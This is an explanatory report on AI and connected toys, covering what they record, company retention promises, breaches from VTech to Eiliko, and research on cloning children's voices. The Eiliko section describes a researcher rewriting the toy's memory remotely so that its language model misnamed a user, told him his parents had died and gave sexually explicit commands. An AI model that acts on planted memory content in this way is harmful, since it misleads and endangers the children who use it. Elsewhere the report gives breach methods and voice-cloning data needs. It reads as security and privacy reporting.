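# Children's voice recordings from connected toys: the risks of cloning and surveillance, and the rules that reduce them

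## What does a connected toy record, and where does the recording go?

A connected toy exchanges data with a phone, an app or a server. An AI toy is a connected toy that holds open conversation using a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which writes new text in reply to text. Most AI toys are stuffed animals or small robots with a microphone, a loudspeaker and a Wi-Fi chip, and their makers aim them at children aged about three to twelve. According to a medical-journal report cited in TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026), worldwide sales reached about 22 million in 2025. According to a senators' letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), an Amazon search for "AI toys" in early 2026 returned more than 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999.

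Connected toys send what a child says at home to computers elsewhere, which raises two concerns. One is voice cloning, in which software imitates a short recording of a person, called the reference clip, to speak new words in that person's voice. The other is surveillance, in which somebody hears, reads or profiles what goes on in a child's bedroom. Cloning and surveillance require different data, so the risk of each depends largely on which by-products of a conversation a company keeps.

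### From recorded messages to open conversation

Toys have been sending children's voices to servers for about a decade. CloudPets, plush animals that went on sale in 2015, carried voice messages between a child and a parent's phone through a server. The company had to store the recordings to deliver them, and in 2017 security researchers found them exposed online. To talk to Mattel's Hello Barbie, also from 2015, a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke. Servers belonging to the company ToyTalk turned the speech into text and picked a reply from about 8,000 lines prepared by writers. ToyTalk needed the audio only to find out what the child had said, but it kept the recordings and let parents play them back.

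The AI toys sold since about 2024 process speech the way Hello Barbie did, but their replies come from a language model instead of a script. The maker still has little reason to keep the audio once software has turned it into text, because the language model needs only the text. But Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, that free-flowing conversation draws out more personal information, since a child may come to treat the toy as a trusted friend without realising that a company is behind it.

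### One sentence on its way through the toy

Connected toys differ in what makes them start recording. Murray and colleagues bought toys that use each of the main triggers. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, records only while the child holds down a button in its paw. The researchers consider this the safest design because it gives the user the most control. Miko 3, more or less a tablet on wheels, listens for a wake word ("Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko") and keeps recording for ten seconds after the speaker stops. Grok, a plush rocket from the company Curio, listens and records for as long as it is on. It surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

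Curio describes the same behaviour more gently, saying its toys listen only when the user has deliberately turned them on. The user does this by holding the power button or shaking the toy hard enough. The toy dings, then listens until someone tells it to turn off, holds the button again or leaves it inactive for ten minutes. Both accounts can be true, but children do shake stuffed toys and may turn one on without meaning to. Once on, the toy has no wake word or button to separate remarks meant for it from other talk in the room.

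Toys that listen for a wake word can activate by mistake and capture speech that nobody directed at them. For the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), reviewers at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tried three AI toys: Miko 3, Curio's Grem, and Bondu, a plush dinosaur from a company of the same name. They found that some of the toys could not reliably tell speech addressed to them from television, household noise or other children playing. Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026) warns that the robot may pick up background audio, including other people's voices, and leaves families to notify visitors where the law requires it.

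After the trigger fires, the toy records the girl's sentence, and this raw audio usually leaves the house. Curio says its toy encrypts the audio and sends it over Wi-Fi to the company's servers, using Bluetooth only for setup. Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a written transcript, which doesn't contain her voice. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, Embodied's robot Moxie sent its recordings to Google for this step, but analysed the child's pictures internally and deleted the originals from the robot. Speech can be handled similarly through on-device processing, which analyses her words inside the toy or a hub at home without sending the audio to a server.

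The transcript then goes to a language model, often with earlier parts of the conversation and whatever the parents have entered about the child. The model writes a reply, speech-synthesis software turns it into sound in the toy's character voice, and the toy plays it. By the time the girl hears the answer, several companies may hold copies of data from the exchange.

### What stays behind, and what someone could do with it

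The raw audio reveals the most. It contains the girl's words and voice, perhaps her mood, and the speech of anyone else who was talking. It can also serve as a reference clip for cloning her voice, and current cloning software may need only a few seconds of audio.

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers summarising how a voice sounds. Software uses it to compare or copy voices, and a toy that recognises its owner by voice may well compute one. Laws usually call a stored voice measurement used for identification a voiceprint, which is slightly misleading because a voice is not unique in the way a fingerprint is. Some cloning systems convert the reference clip to an embedding and generate new speech from that, so a thief with such a system could use a stolen embedding instead of the recording. The system would have to work with that kind of embedding, because embeddings from one system are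 generally useless in another.

Cloning the child's voice requires the audio, because a transcript preserves what she said, such as that Grandma is coming on Friday, but not how she sounds. For surveillance, though, text may be the more dangerous form, because anyone who obtains thousands of transcripts can quickly search them for a name or a school. The data that the toy company Bondu left open to anyone with a Gmail account consisted of chat logs and personal details, as described in the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

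Companies also build a profile of the child. Parents supply a name, a birthday and favourite things, and the rest comes from play. Common Sense Media lists usage patterns, analysis of emotional tone, and inferences about the child's development and interests, but doesn't say which toys each item applies to.

A toy's spoken replies can reveal private information even though the voice is synthetic, because they often repeat what the child said. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) reports that US Senate staff found that anyone could download Miko's side of thousands of conversations, and that the files often contained children's names. Miko's chief executive, Sneh Vaswani, denied any breach and said that the company does not store children's voice recordings. That may well be true, but the toy's replies could still reveal children's names.

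Connected toys also collect account and device data, such as a parent's email address, payment details, device identifiers and the home's IP address. These data reveal little about a conversation by themselves, but they can link a transcript to a household. Bondu, for example, also collects the precise location of the parent's phone to pair the toy and connect it to Wi-Fi.

### Who may hold the data

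The toy brand is seldom the only company involved. A platform supplier may provide the voice-and-chatbot system that the brand builds into its product. A cloud host rents out the servers, a speech-recognition service turns the raw audio into text, and a model provider receives the transcript. One firm can fill several of these roles. *AI toys monitor children with technology from Microsoft, OpenAI and Epic Games*, published by the trade fair organiser Spielwarenmesse, describes Curio's toys as sending children's requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an OpenAI model answers them.

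Families cannot always find out who these companies are. In the privacy policy that Murray and colleagues read in late 2025, Curio named four outside companies that might collect or maintain children's information: Kids Web Services, Azure Cognitive Services, OpenAI and Perplexity AI. Curio's guide for parents, *Is My Child's AI Toy Safe From Hackers?*, names only the first two. It refers to the model provider as a third-party AI service that holds data for the length of a single conversation. The guide also advises parents to treat undisclosed third parties as a bad sign. Kumma's owners can choose among several models, and Murray and colleagues presume that the company running the chosen model receives at least the transcripts.

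### What the companies promise

A retention period is how long a company keeps data before deleting it. Curio and Miko both profess compliance with COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the US law on collecting data online from children under 13. Their stated terms, set beside those in Bondu's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which dates from four months before the exposure of its chat logs, look like this:

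| Company | Child's raw audio | Transcripts | Outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio | Deletes it after transcription | Deletes them after 90 days, or sooner if a parent chooses | Names two; leaves the model provider unnamed |
| Miko | Deletes voice commands after transcription; keeps audio that users create in certain games | Keeps them, "without Personal Data", until the account's deletion | Lists categories, including speech-to-text providers |
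| Bondu | Does not keep it after a third party has converted it to text | Keeps them until 12 months after the account closes | Lists types of supplier |

The three promises to delete ordinary voice commands are nearly the same. Deletion reduces the risk of cloning because nobody can steal a deleted recording. But the promises cover only storage. The audio still leaves the toy, and at Bondu an outside company handles it in transit. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the recordings are deleted.

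FoloToy's policy differs from Curio's, and neither is more private in every respect. Murray and colleagues could find no terms covering Kumma's data in 2025, but FoloToy now publishes a schedule under which it keeps audio and transcripts for up to 24 hours, and the child's name and birthday until a parent deletes them. On paper, a thief who broke into FoloToy's servers would find up to a day of children's voices and transcripts, while Curio's servers should hold almost no audio but three months of transcripts.

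Miko's terms are the most detailed of the group and the hardest to reconcile. Miko promises in its marketing that it stores no voice recordings, which conflicts with the exception for audio from games. Its policy also states that it does not share audio files of voice commands with third parties, yet it lists speech-to-text providers among the suppliers with which it may share any personal information. Miko reserves the right to collect a user's face, voice and "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after the last use, but according to its retention schedule, wake-word training and face training take place entirely on the robot. Miko does not make clear whether the stored voice data includes anything like a speaker embedding, or whether any of it reaches a server, where an embedding could remain after every recording had been deleted.

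It is unclear how long Miko keeps transcripts. It deletes them with the account, 24 months after the account becomes "inactive", and defines an inactive account as one that has gone 24 months without a login or other meaningful use. Read literally, this means Miko keeps transcripts for four years after the last use. But its procedure for warning parents starts 30 days before the inactivity period ends, which suggests that it keeps them for two years.

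Bondu's countdown to deletion starts only when a family closes its account, so transcripts from a toy that is no longer used could stay on the server indefinitely. Bondu says on its website that it anonymises conversation data and does not use voice to train models. Anonymising a conversation is difficult when a child mentions her grandmother, her school and her own name. Curio says its 90-day retention period is for quality improvement and safety checks, and that it does not train its AI on conversations.

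### What testers saw

Parents must rely mainly on the app to check what a toy records. Common Sense Media found that Grem and Bondu give parents written transcripts, while Miko 3 does not. The transcripts were missing words without explanation, and supposedly real-time alerts about risky content arrived late. In one test on an account set to age eight, Bondu flagged a series of self-harm statements for parents but did not flag the next exchange, in which it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals. Parents therefore cannot treat the transcripts or alerts as a full record of a child's conversations with the toy.

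The reviewers judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". According to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Curio responded that it had developed its layered safety system with about 2,000 families over two years. Bondu said on its website that it had received no complaints of unsafe behaviour from thousands of families in 18 months of trials. Neither response addresses what the toys record.

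The assessment is good evidence that false activations happen, but weak evidence of how often, because it gives no count. Common Sense Media's own researchers did the testing, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. Most of their privacy findings apply to "some" AI toys, so they don't establish that any particular one of the three uses data for advertising or listens constantly. In the organisation's companion poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data, and 19% would accept storage only if the data stayed on the device. Curio, Miko and Bondu all keep transcripts on their servers.

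## What have breaches and security tests of toys exposed?

Outsiders have reached children's data on the servers of at least five makers of connected toys since 2015. An anonymous intruder got into VTech's servers, and extortionists found the CloudPets database. At Bondu, Miko and Energize Lab, the only outsiders known to have got in were security researchers and US Senate staff. These incidents help check privacy policies because they reveal what data a company actually keeps.

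### VTech, 2015

VTech, a Hong Kong company, makes tablets and other electronic toys for young children. In November 2015 someone broke into its servers and copied the names, email addresses, passwords and home addresses of 4,833,678 parents, along with the first names, genders and birthdays of more than 200,000 children. The intruder then contacted the technology news site Motherboard.

Motherboard asked Troy Hunt, a security researcher, to check whether the data was genuine. Hunt runs a service that alerts people when their details appear in a breach. He recounts in *When children are breached* that he wrote to 18 subscribers whose details were in the files. Six replied within a day, and all confirmed that the details were theirs.

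The intruder claimed to have used SQL injection, typing database commands into a web form so that the site runs them. Hunt thought this very likely because entering a wrong password on one VTech site displayed the site's own database query. VTech had scrambled parents' passwords so weakly that Hunt recovered one by pasting the scrambled version into Google. The company stored the answers to security questions as plain text, and its sites sent everything unencrypted. Each child's record also included the ID number of a parent's record, so anyone with both files could use a child's first name to find their home address. The average child was five when the account was created.

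VTech had also kept material from Kid Connect, its service for sending messages between a parent's phone and a child's tablet. The intruder found about a year of chat logs, tens of thousands of photographs and several audio files, some apparently of children's voices. Usernames linked most or all of this material to particular people. According to Time, VTech said it encrypted the photos and audio but not the chat logs. If so, the encryption didn't stop the intruder, who gave Motherboard 3,832 image files and a recording of a child.

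VTech had not noticed the break-in. Motherboard's reporter spent days seeking an answer before the company confirmed an intrusion on 14 November and said it had changed its security settings. But the newest child record in the stolen files dates from 16 November, so somebody was still copying data at least two days later. Hunt also found unfixed flaws that let an outsider match every child to a parent. He advised VTech to take the service offline, and the company shut down its app store and a dozen websites.

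VTech later put the number of children affected by its breach at more than 6.3 million, nearly 28 times the 227,622 records that Troy Hunt had counted. It eventually paid a penalty in the United States. Fortune (2015) reported that the intruder had promised to do "nothing" with the data. Hunt said he wouldn't trust the intruder, but he thought very few people had copies.

### CloudPets, 2016–17

CloudPets exposed far more children's voice recordings than VTech, which lost a handful of audio files, because the whole product was built around recorded messages. Its owner, the Californian company Spiral Toys, had left a database of users and messages on a server that anyone could open without a password. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had already listed it.

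The fullest account is Hunt's *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed*. Screenshots of the database showed 821,296 user accounts and 2,182,337 voice-message records. Each record gave the address of a sound file on Amazon's storage service, not the audio itself, and anyone with the address could download the file without logging in. Hunt confirmed this with a message he had recorded. He also listened to a few families' clips with their permission, including one in which a girl of about four told her parents she loved them. The 2.2 million messages include those from parents and relatives, so fewer are recordings of children, but Hunt gives no breakdown.

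Attackers could also reach the recordings through the parents' passwords. Spiral Toys had scrambled these with a good method, but it accepted passwords of a single letter, and its tutorial video showed a user choosing "qwe". Hunt tried a few of the most common passwords against the data and quickly cracked many of the parents' passwords. Anyone who did the same could log in as the parent and play the messages in the app.

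The exposure lasted at least 12 days and probably longer. Shodan's history shows the database open on 25 December 2016, the earliest date it covers, and again on 5 January. By 7 January somebody had deleted the original data and left a new database named PLEASE_READ. Two similar databases appeared the next day. Hunt did not see the contents, but at the time extortionists were leaving databases named PLEASE_READ on many unprotected servers, with a demand for one bitcoin. Shodan found nothing open on 13 January. By then copies of the data were circulating, and someone in contact with traders of stolen data later sent Hunt about 583,000 of the account records.

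The recordings remained unsafe after the database was closed. In late February, anyone with the address of Hunt's own test message could still access it, so whoever had copied the message records in December could probably still have downloaded children's messages two months later.

Two people who had independently found the database made four attempts to report it between 30 December and 4 January, three to Spiral Toys and one to its hosting provider. One of these warnings was in the company's support system. Spiral Toys' shares were worth less than half a cent by then, and Hunt suspected that the company had more or less stopped operating. It did not tell parents about the exposed data. A man at a workshop Hunt was teaching had heard nothing about it, although the data included his account, dated Christmas Day, when his daughter got the toy.

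Once the story was public, the chief executive, Mark Myers, called reports of leaked recordings "completely false", according to Consumerist's *CloudPets “Smart” Toys Leak More Than 2M Voice Recordings, Other Personal Data* (2017). He first said the company had never received the warnings, then that you don't respond to "some random person" about a breach. In a notice to California's attorney general, Spiral Toys dated the repair to 9 January, more than six weeks before acknowledging the problem. It also said it had invalidated all passwords, but Hunt could still log in with his old one, "abc".

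Strangers copied account data and could also access the addresses of the sound files, but Hunt says nobody knows how many files anyone downloaded. Myers may therefore be right that nobody took the recordings in bulk. CNN (2017) accurately described 2.2 million recordings as exposed. Consumerist's headline said they had leaked, which goes further than the evidence.

The toy also had a flaw unrelated to the server. Paul Stone of the firm Context Security found that CloudPets used none of Bluetooth's built-in security features, so a stranger within Bluetooth range could connect to the toy and turn it into a listening device. The open database, by contrast, exposed every customer to anyone on the internet. Stone had been trying to reach Spiral Toys since October 2016 and had received no reply.

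### Bondu, January 2026

Nine years later, Bondu's flaw was almost as simple. Its administration panel checked that users had a Google account but not that they worked for the company. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) writes that a neighbour who had ordered two of Bondu's plush dinosaurs asked him, as a security researcher, whether they were safe. He passed the question on to Joel, a friend in the same field. About half an hour into his search, Joel noticed the address of an unfamiliar Bondu site in the technical information that the company's web server sends to browsers. He took the site for a parents' page, logged in with Google, and reached the administration panel.

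Through the panel, the two men could read all the roughly 50,000 chat logs of children's conversations. They could also see each child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes, the names of family members, and the goals that parents had set. The panel also showed whether a toy was awake and, from its IP address, its approximate location. Another flaw, in the interface through which Bondu's software requests data, let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number.

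Bondu used the transcripts it stored as the toy's memory. Thacker found that its server passed earlier conversations to the language models behind the toy, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini.

Bondu also stored audio of children. Thacker praises the company for keeping recordings in a separate storage area that deleted them automatically after a set period, which he doesn't specify. This seems to conflict with Bondu's promise not to keep audio after transcription, though the period may have been very short, or the recordings may have been waiting to be transcribed. Thacker doesn't list the recordings among the data that he and Joel could open, and he says the panel offered no way to listen through a toy's microphone.

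The panel let an administrator update a toy's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Thacker does not say whether an intruder could have installed altered firmware. If one could, the panel's lack of a listening function would have been little protection.

Bondu reacted much faster than VTech or Spiral Toys. Joel emailed its support team at 4:43 pm on 10 January, then found the chief executive on LinkedIn and sent him a full report at 6:44 pm. The panel was offline ten minutes later. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, which must be an error because GPT-5 did not yet exist.) Engineers worked through the night, fixed the reported flaws by the next day and found a few more themselves. They told Thacker that their access logs showed no unauthorised visitors except the researchers. Thacker does not say how long the panel had been open, and nobody outside the company has confirmed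 what the logs show.

The incident also revealed how many people inside Bondu could read the chats. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026), which covers Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to the company, quotes Bondu's website as limiting access to "authorized core team members" who need it. According to Thacker, the whole team had access because everyone shared customer-support work. Both statements may be true of a small company, but parents reading the website would probably have expected fewer people to have access.

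### Miko, February 2026

Staff working for the US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal recorded the network traffic between a Miko 3 robot and the company's servers. They found a public store of what appeared to be all the toy's spoken replies going back to December 2025, according to the senators' letter to Miko of 11 February (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). Without logging in, anyone could download the toy's side of thousands, and possibly tens of thousands, of conversations with children.

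The files that toy maker Miko exposed contained its toys' replies in a synthetic voice, and the replies often included children's names. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, Miko took the files down after it received the senators' letter. The senators do not say whether anyone else had downloaded the files before then.

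The senators' staff found nothing to contradict the chief executive's statement that Miko stores no recordings of children, but their test could not have shown whether it was true. The senators asked Miko for a decrypted sample of the robot's traffic, which suggests that their staff could see how often the robot contacted the company but could not read everything it sent.

When the senators asked Miko about its compliance with COPPA, the company cited its certification by kidSAFE, a seal programme for children's products. Bondu advertised two certifications on its website. Despite these certifications, each company had a flaw that outsiders found with ordinary tools, in Bondu's case within an hour.

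### Eiliko, October 2026

The largest exposure by number of conversations came to light in October 2026 and involved Eiliko, a small talking robot made by Energize Lab that adults use as well as children. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by the technology site The Verge. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, and more than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

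Energize Lab's service had analysed the conversations to build these profiles, which listed names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits alongside email and IP addresses. According to her profile, a 52-year-old woman had difficulty trusting her family and felt isolated. Azdoufal could also search all the conversations by keyword. A search for "suicide" returned passages in which users had asked about death.

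The Verge checked that the access was real and current. Its reporter, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the complete transcript, including the robot's assurance that Hollister's secrets were safe.

Azdoufal also changed what the robot said by rewriting its memory remotely. It then called Hollister "Martha", told him that his parents had died in a car accident and insisted that the Earth was flat. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car. *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) describes the attack as a hijacking of the toy's personality. Azdoufal said that an attacker could have done the same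 to the entire fleet at once. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

Unlike the other two exposures of 2026, this one included sound recorded in people's homes. The service kept photographs of children and short audio recordings at public web addresses. The audio included brief commands to the robots and a longer recording with a baby crying in the background.

### Text and voice in the five incidents

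The table shows what outsiders could access in each case. The one exception is Bondu's audio, which the company held but the researchers did not report accessing.

| Incident | Child's raw audio | Transcripts or written messages | Toy's replies | Account details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTech, 2015 | Several files, some apparently of children | About a year of chats between parents and children | None reported | 4.8 million parents; more than 6.3 million children |
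| CloudPets, 2016–17 | Addresses of 2,182,337 messages from children and adults | None reported | None reported | 821,296 accounts |
| Bondu, January 2026 | Held for a limited time; no access reported | About 50,000 chat logs | Included in the chat logs | Children's names and birth dates, relatives' names, device data |
| Miko, February 2026 | None found | None found | Thousands of audio files in a synthetic voice | None found, but the replies often included names |
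| Eiliko, October 2026 | Short clips; speakers' ages mostly unknown | 13 million conversations | Included in the conversations | More than 31,000 child profiles; email and IP addresses |

The Bondu and Miko cases, taken alone, suggest that AI toys leak what children say but not the sound of their voices. The toys' design gives some reason to expect this, since an AI toy has little use for audio after transcribing it. The text accumulates for months, but the audio does not if the company does as it promises.

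Eiliko is an exception to this tendency, because its makers kept some audio even though they had text for everything the toy seems to need. TechSpot does not report who was speaking or how many clips there were, so it is unclear how useful the clips would be for cloning a child's voice. A one-word command is a poor reference clip, but several from the same child might be enough.

The absence of audio from the other two cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neither test inventoried everything on the company's servers. Thacker and Joel deliberately opened no more than they needed to prove the flaw, and the Senate staff described their test as preliminary. Bondu did store recordings, but automatically deleted them on a schedule. A thief who got into that storage area once could have taken only the recordings not yet deleted, while one with lasting access could have copied each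 new batch before it was deleted.

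## How well can current software clone a child's voice?

Current software needs only about four seconds of a child's speech to generate new sentences in a clear, childlike voice. How closely that voice resembles the particular child is much less certain. Researchers who clone children's voices mostly want to improve speech recognition, so they measure whether the words are clear and seldom test whether listeners would mistake the clone for the child. Tests on adults suggest that a stranger would often accept a good clone as genuine, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with parents.

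### How software copies a voice

Text-to-speech software traditionally offered a few fixed voices, each made from studio recordings of a professional actor. Developers of voice-cloning software instead train a model on recordings of many people, so it learns how the same words sound in different voices. The model can then use a reference clip of a new speaker to generate sentences that person never spoke. Researchers call this method "zero-shot" because the model adapts to the new speaker as it generates speech, without further training (King, 2026, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*).

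Some systems represent a voice as a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. Jain, Yiwere and colleagues (2022) built such a system for children from three neural networks, described in *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-tuning Results*. The first turns the reference clip into an embedding of 256 numbers. The second combines the embedding with the new text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. The third turns the spectrogram into sound. Many newer systems work more like a chatbot, generating speech piece by piece as a continuation of their input.

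A short clip doesn't show how its speaker would say a different sentence. In King's example, "I like apples", a speaker might stress any of the three words. Averaging the possibilities produces a reading that no human would use, so newer models pick one plausible reading from the range they have learned. A child's clip supplies the sound of the voice, but much of the clone's delivery has to come from other people's speech, and most of those people are probably adults.

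Engineers usually judge a clone by two measurements, both described in *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025). A similarity score compares the embeddings of the clone and the reference clip, where 1 is a perfect match. To find the word error rate, engineers run speech recognition on the clone and divide the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words it was meant to say. A clone with a low word error rate is intelligible but may sound nothing like the speaker.

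Similarity scores can be unreliable for voices that are rare in the training data. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well cloning represents queer and transgender speakers, applied three similarity measures to the same clones. For one cloning system, these speakers' clones scored better than other people's on one measure and worse on another, and the third showed no significant difference. Nobody has repeated the comparison for children, but their voices are also scarce in training data, so a single similarity score for a child's clone may also be unreliable.

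### Why children's voices are harder

Jain and colleagues put the pitch of adult voices at 70 to 250 Hz (vibrations per second) and that of children's voices at 200 to 500 Hz. Children also have a shorter vocal tract (the passage from the larynx to the lips), which raises the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. A model can't produce a convincing child's voice just by raising the pitch of an adult's, because the resonances would still be those of an adult.

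Children also speak differently from adults. They draw out individual sounds, mispronounce words, hesitate at the start of a phrase and sometimes don't finish it. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) add that children's pitch varies more widely and that they articulate less precisely. Software that smooths out these irregularities makes the speech easier to follow but less like a child's.

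The other difficulty is a shortage of training data. In 2022 the largest freely available research collection of children's speech was My Science Tutor, or MyST, in which 1,371 pupils talk to a virtual science tutor for a total of 393 hours. Less than half of it had transcripts, and only about 19 hours remained after Jain and colleagues removed recordings that were noisy, untranscribed or the wrong length. OmniVoice, the model that Goodarzi and colleagues used, was trained on 581,000 hours of speech in many languages. Goodarzi and colleagues attribute the shortage of children's recordings partly to privacy regulations.

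### The first attempts, in 2022

Jain and colleagues first trained several standard models on children's recordings alone. The better results had a childlike pitch, but nobody could make out the words. The team then trained a model on adult speech and adapted it with 19 hours of children's speech. This model could produce childlike speech from samples as short as five seconds.

Twenty listeners rated sentences in the cloned voices of four children. The clones scored 3.95 out of five for intelligibility and 3.89 for naturalness, compared with 4.21 and 4.05 for real recordings of the children. The clones were weakest at the ends of phrases, where words could be distorted or missing. These ratings are good for such a small amount of data, but the listeners judged only whether the speech was clear and natural, not how closely it matched the real child's voice.

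The team used software for that comparison, and the clones' average similarity score was 0.81. Separate batches of genuine recordings from the same child scored about 0.95, while children compared with adults mostly scored 0.3 to 0.4. The clones had therefore clearly captured some features of the children's voices. However, the team calculated the score with the same network that had guided the cloning, which probably inflated the result.

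The four children were also among those with the most speech in the training data, about six to nine minutes each, so the model had been trained on their voices before it received the five-second sample. An intruder with one clip from a toy would normally be cloning a child whose voice was not in the training data, which is harder.

### The Fraunhofer study of 2026

A November 2026 study by Goodarzi and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology in Germany came closer to the intruder's situation. They used a general-purpose cloning model without training it further on the children's voices. They chose one clip per child from up to 80 children in each of two collections. Each clip was as close to four seconds as possible and at least two seconds long. The collections were MyST and ENNI, and the ENNI recordings are of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures.

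OmniVoice generated up to 16,000 sentences per collection from these clips, or 200 for each child. The team wanted to know whether synthetic speech could replace real recordings for training speech recognition software, which makes more mistakes with children than with adults. They trained the recogniser Whisper on different mixtures of real and synthetic speech, then tested it on recordings of real children whose voices were not in its training data. The table gives the word error rates.

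| Extra training for the recogniser | Error on ENNI stories | Error on MyST conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Cloned ENNI voices speaking ENNI text | 16.4% | 21.0% |
| Real ENNI recordings | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Real and cloned ENNI speech together | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Cloned MyST voices speaking ENNI text | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Cloned ENNI voices speaking MyST text | 24.5% | 20.6% |

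Training on clones cut the recogniser's error on ENNI from 19.8% to 16.4%, about 30% of the improvement that real recordings gave. Much of this benefit seems to have come from the words rather than the voices, so the 30% doesn't measure how closely the clones resembled the children. The recogniser did nearly as well when trained on the voices of children from the other collection speaking the ENNI text, but worse than with no training at all when trained on the ENNI children's voices speaking about science. Cutting the number of cloned voices from 80 to five made hardly any difference.

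Whisper's error rate before any extra training is a better clue to the quality of the clones. Whisper got 7.7% of the words wrong in the cloned ENNI speech and 19.8% in real children's speech, so the clones were much easier for it to transcribe. This is partly because the researchers had removed "um" and "uh" from the text, but they also report that the synthetic voices differ from real children's in rhythm, intonation and articulation.

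In 2022, Jain and colleagues found the opposite. The recogniser they used got 25.6% of words wrong in cloned speech and 15.3% in real children's speech. The two studies used different recognisers and sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but cloned children's speech appears to have gone from being harder for software to transcribe than real speech to being easier. AIP Publishing describes a similar result for adults, in an experiment by Patti Adank and Han Wang where listeners found voice clones easier to understand than human speakers against background noise.

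Goodarzi and colleagues did not play the clones to listeners who might have recognised the child, and they report no similarity scores. They cite earlier work by Rolland and Abad, who used clones of ten children's voices to improve speech recognition for those same children. That suggests the clones carried at least some traits of each child's voice, though the traits that help speech recognition software may not be the ones a parent would use to identify the child.

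The youngest children in the Fraunhofer study were about seven, but many AI toys are made for children as young as three. A three-year-old's speech differs more from an adult's than a seven-year-old's does, so the results may overstate how well software can clone the youngest users' voices.

### Would a toy's recordings be good enough?

Goodarzi and colleagues say reference clips are usually 3 to 10 seconds long, and AIP Publishing gives 10 seconds as a minimum. These figures indicate how much audio a system needs to produce a voice at all. The tests in which clones fooled listeners often used more. Their recordings ranged from the answers to two short prompts to at least an hour of clean adult speech. No study has measured how a clone of a child's voice improves as the clip gets longer.

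Even light use of a CloudPets toy could have supplied a reference clip for voice cloning. The database exposed in the company's breach listed about 2.2 million recordings, or roughly 2.7 per account. Some families will have left dozens of messages and others none, and parents and relatives recorded an unknown share. If half came from children, the average account would hold one or two messages in a child's voice. One clear four-second message would have matched what the Fraunhofer team used.

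Cloning a child's voice from a toy's recordings requires clear audio of that child, which the toy may not capture. A microphone inside a stuffed animal also picks up rustling fabric, the television and siblings' voices. Jain and colleagues found that MyST recordings shorter than ten seconds contained mostly noise or unintelligible speech, even though those children were talking to a tutor rather than playing with a toy. Some models reproduce the acoustic surroundings of a recording along with the voice, so noise in a clip can carry over into the clone.

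Brief commands like those in the Eiliko exposure may be shorter than the two seconds that the Fraunhofer team required. Open conversation makes the amount of speech much less of an obstacle to cloning. A child who talks to an AI toy for ten minutes may produce dozens of usable sentences, and an intruder with access to all of them could choose the best.

### Would a listener notice?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether people can recognise who is speaking and whether the speech is real. They cloned the voices of 220 adults with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and decided whether the speaker was the same. They judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely answered "same" for two different people with similar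 voices, so they weren't simply giving that answer for every pair.

In the other experiment, 300 people listened to single recordings and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The matching experiment is closer to ordinary life because nobody had warned its participants that some voices might be artificial. People answering the phone generally wonder who is calling and don't consider whether the caller is human.

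Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Fifty listeners labelled clones as human 58% of the time and real people 62%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers made each clone from about four minutes of speech. They removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the cloned and real recordings, which took away cues that would be plentiful in a child's speech.

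Results vary widely in other tests, and much of the variation comes from the cloning system. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 listening studies, many of which put accuracy between 60% and 80%. In the paper's own experiment with 30 people, a light memory task didn't generally make listeners worse at spotting cloned newsreaders. This is only mildly reassuring, because a frightened parent is under a different kind of strain.

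In one of the more pessimistic studies, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on entirely synthetic recordings.

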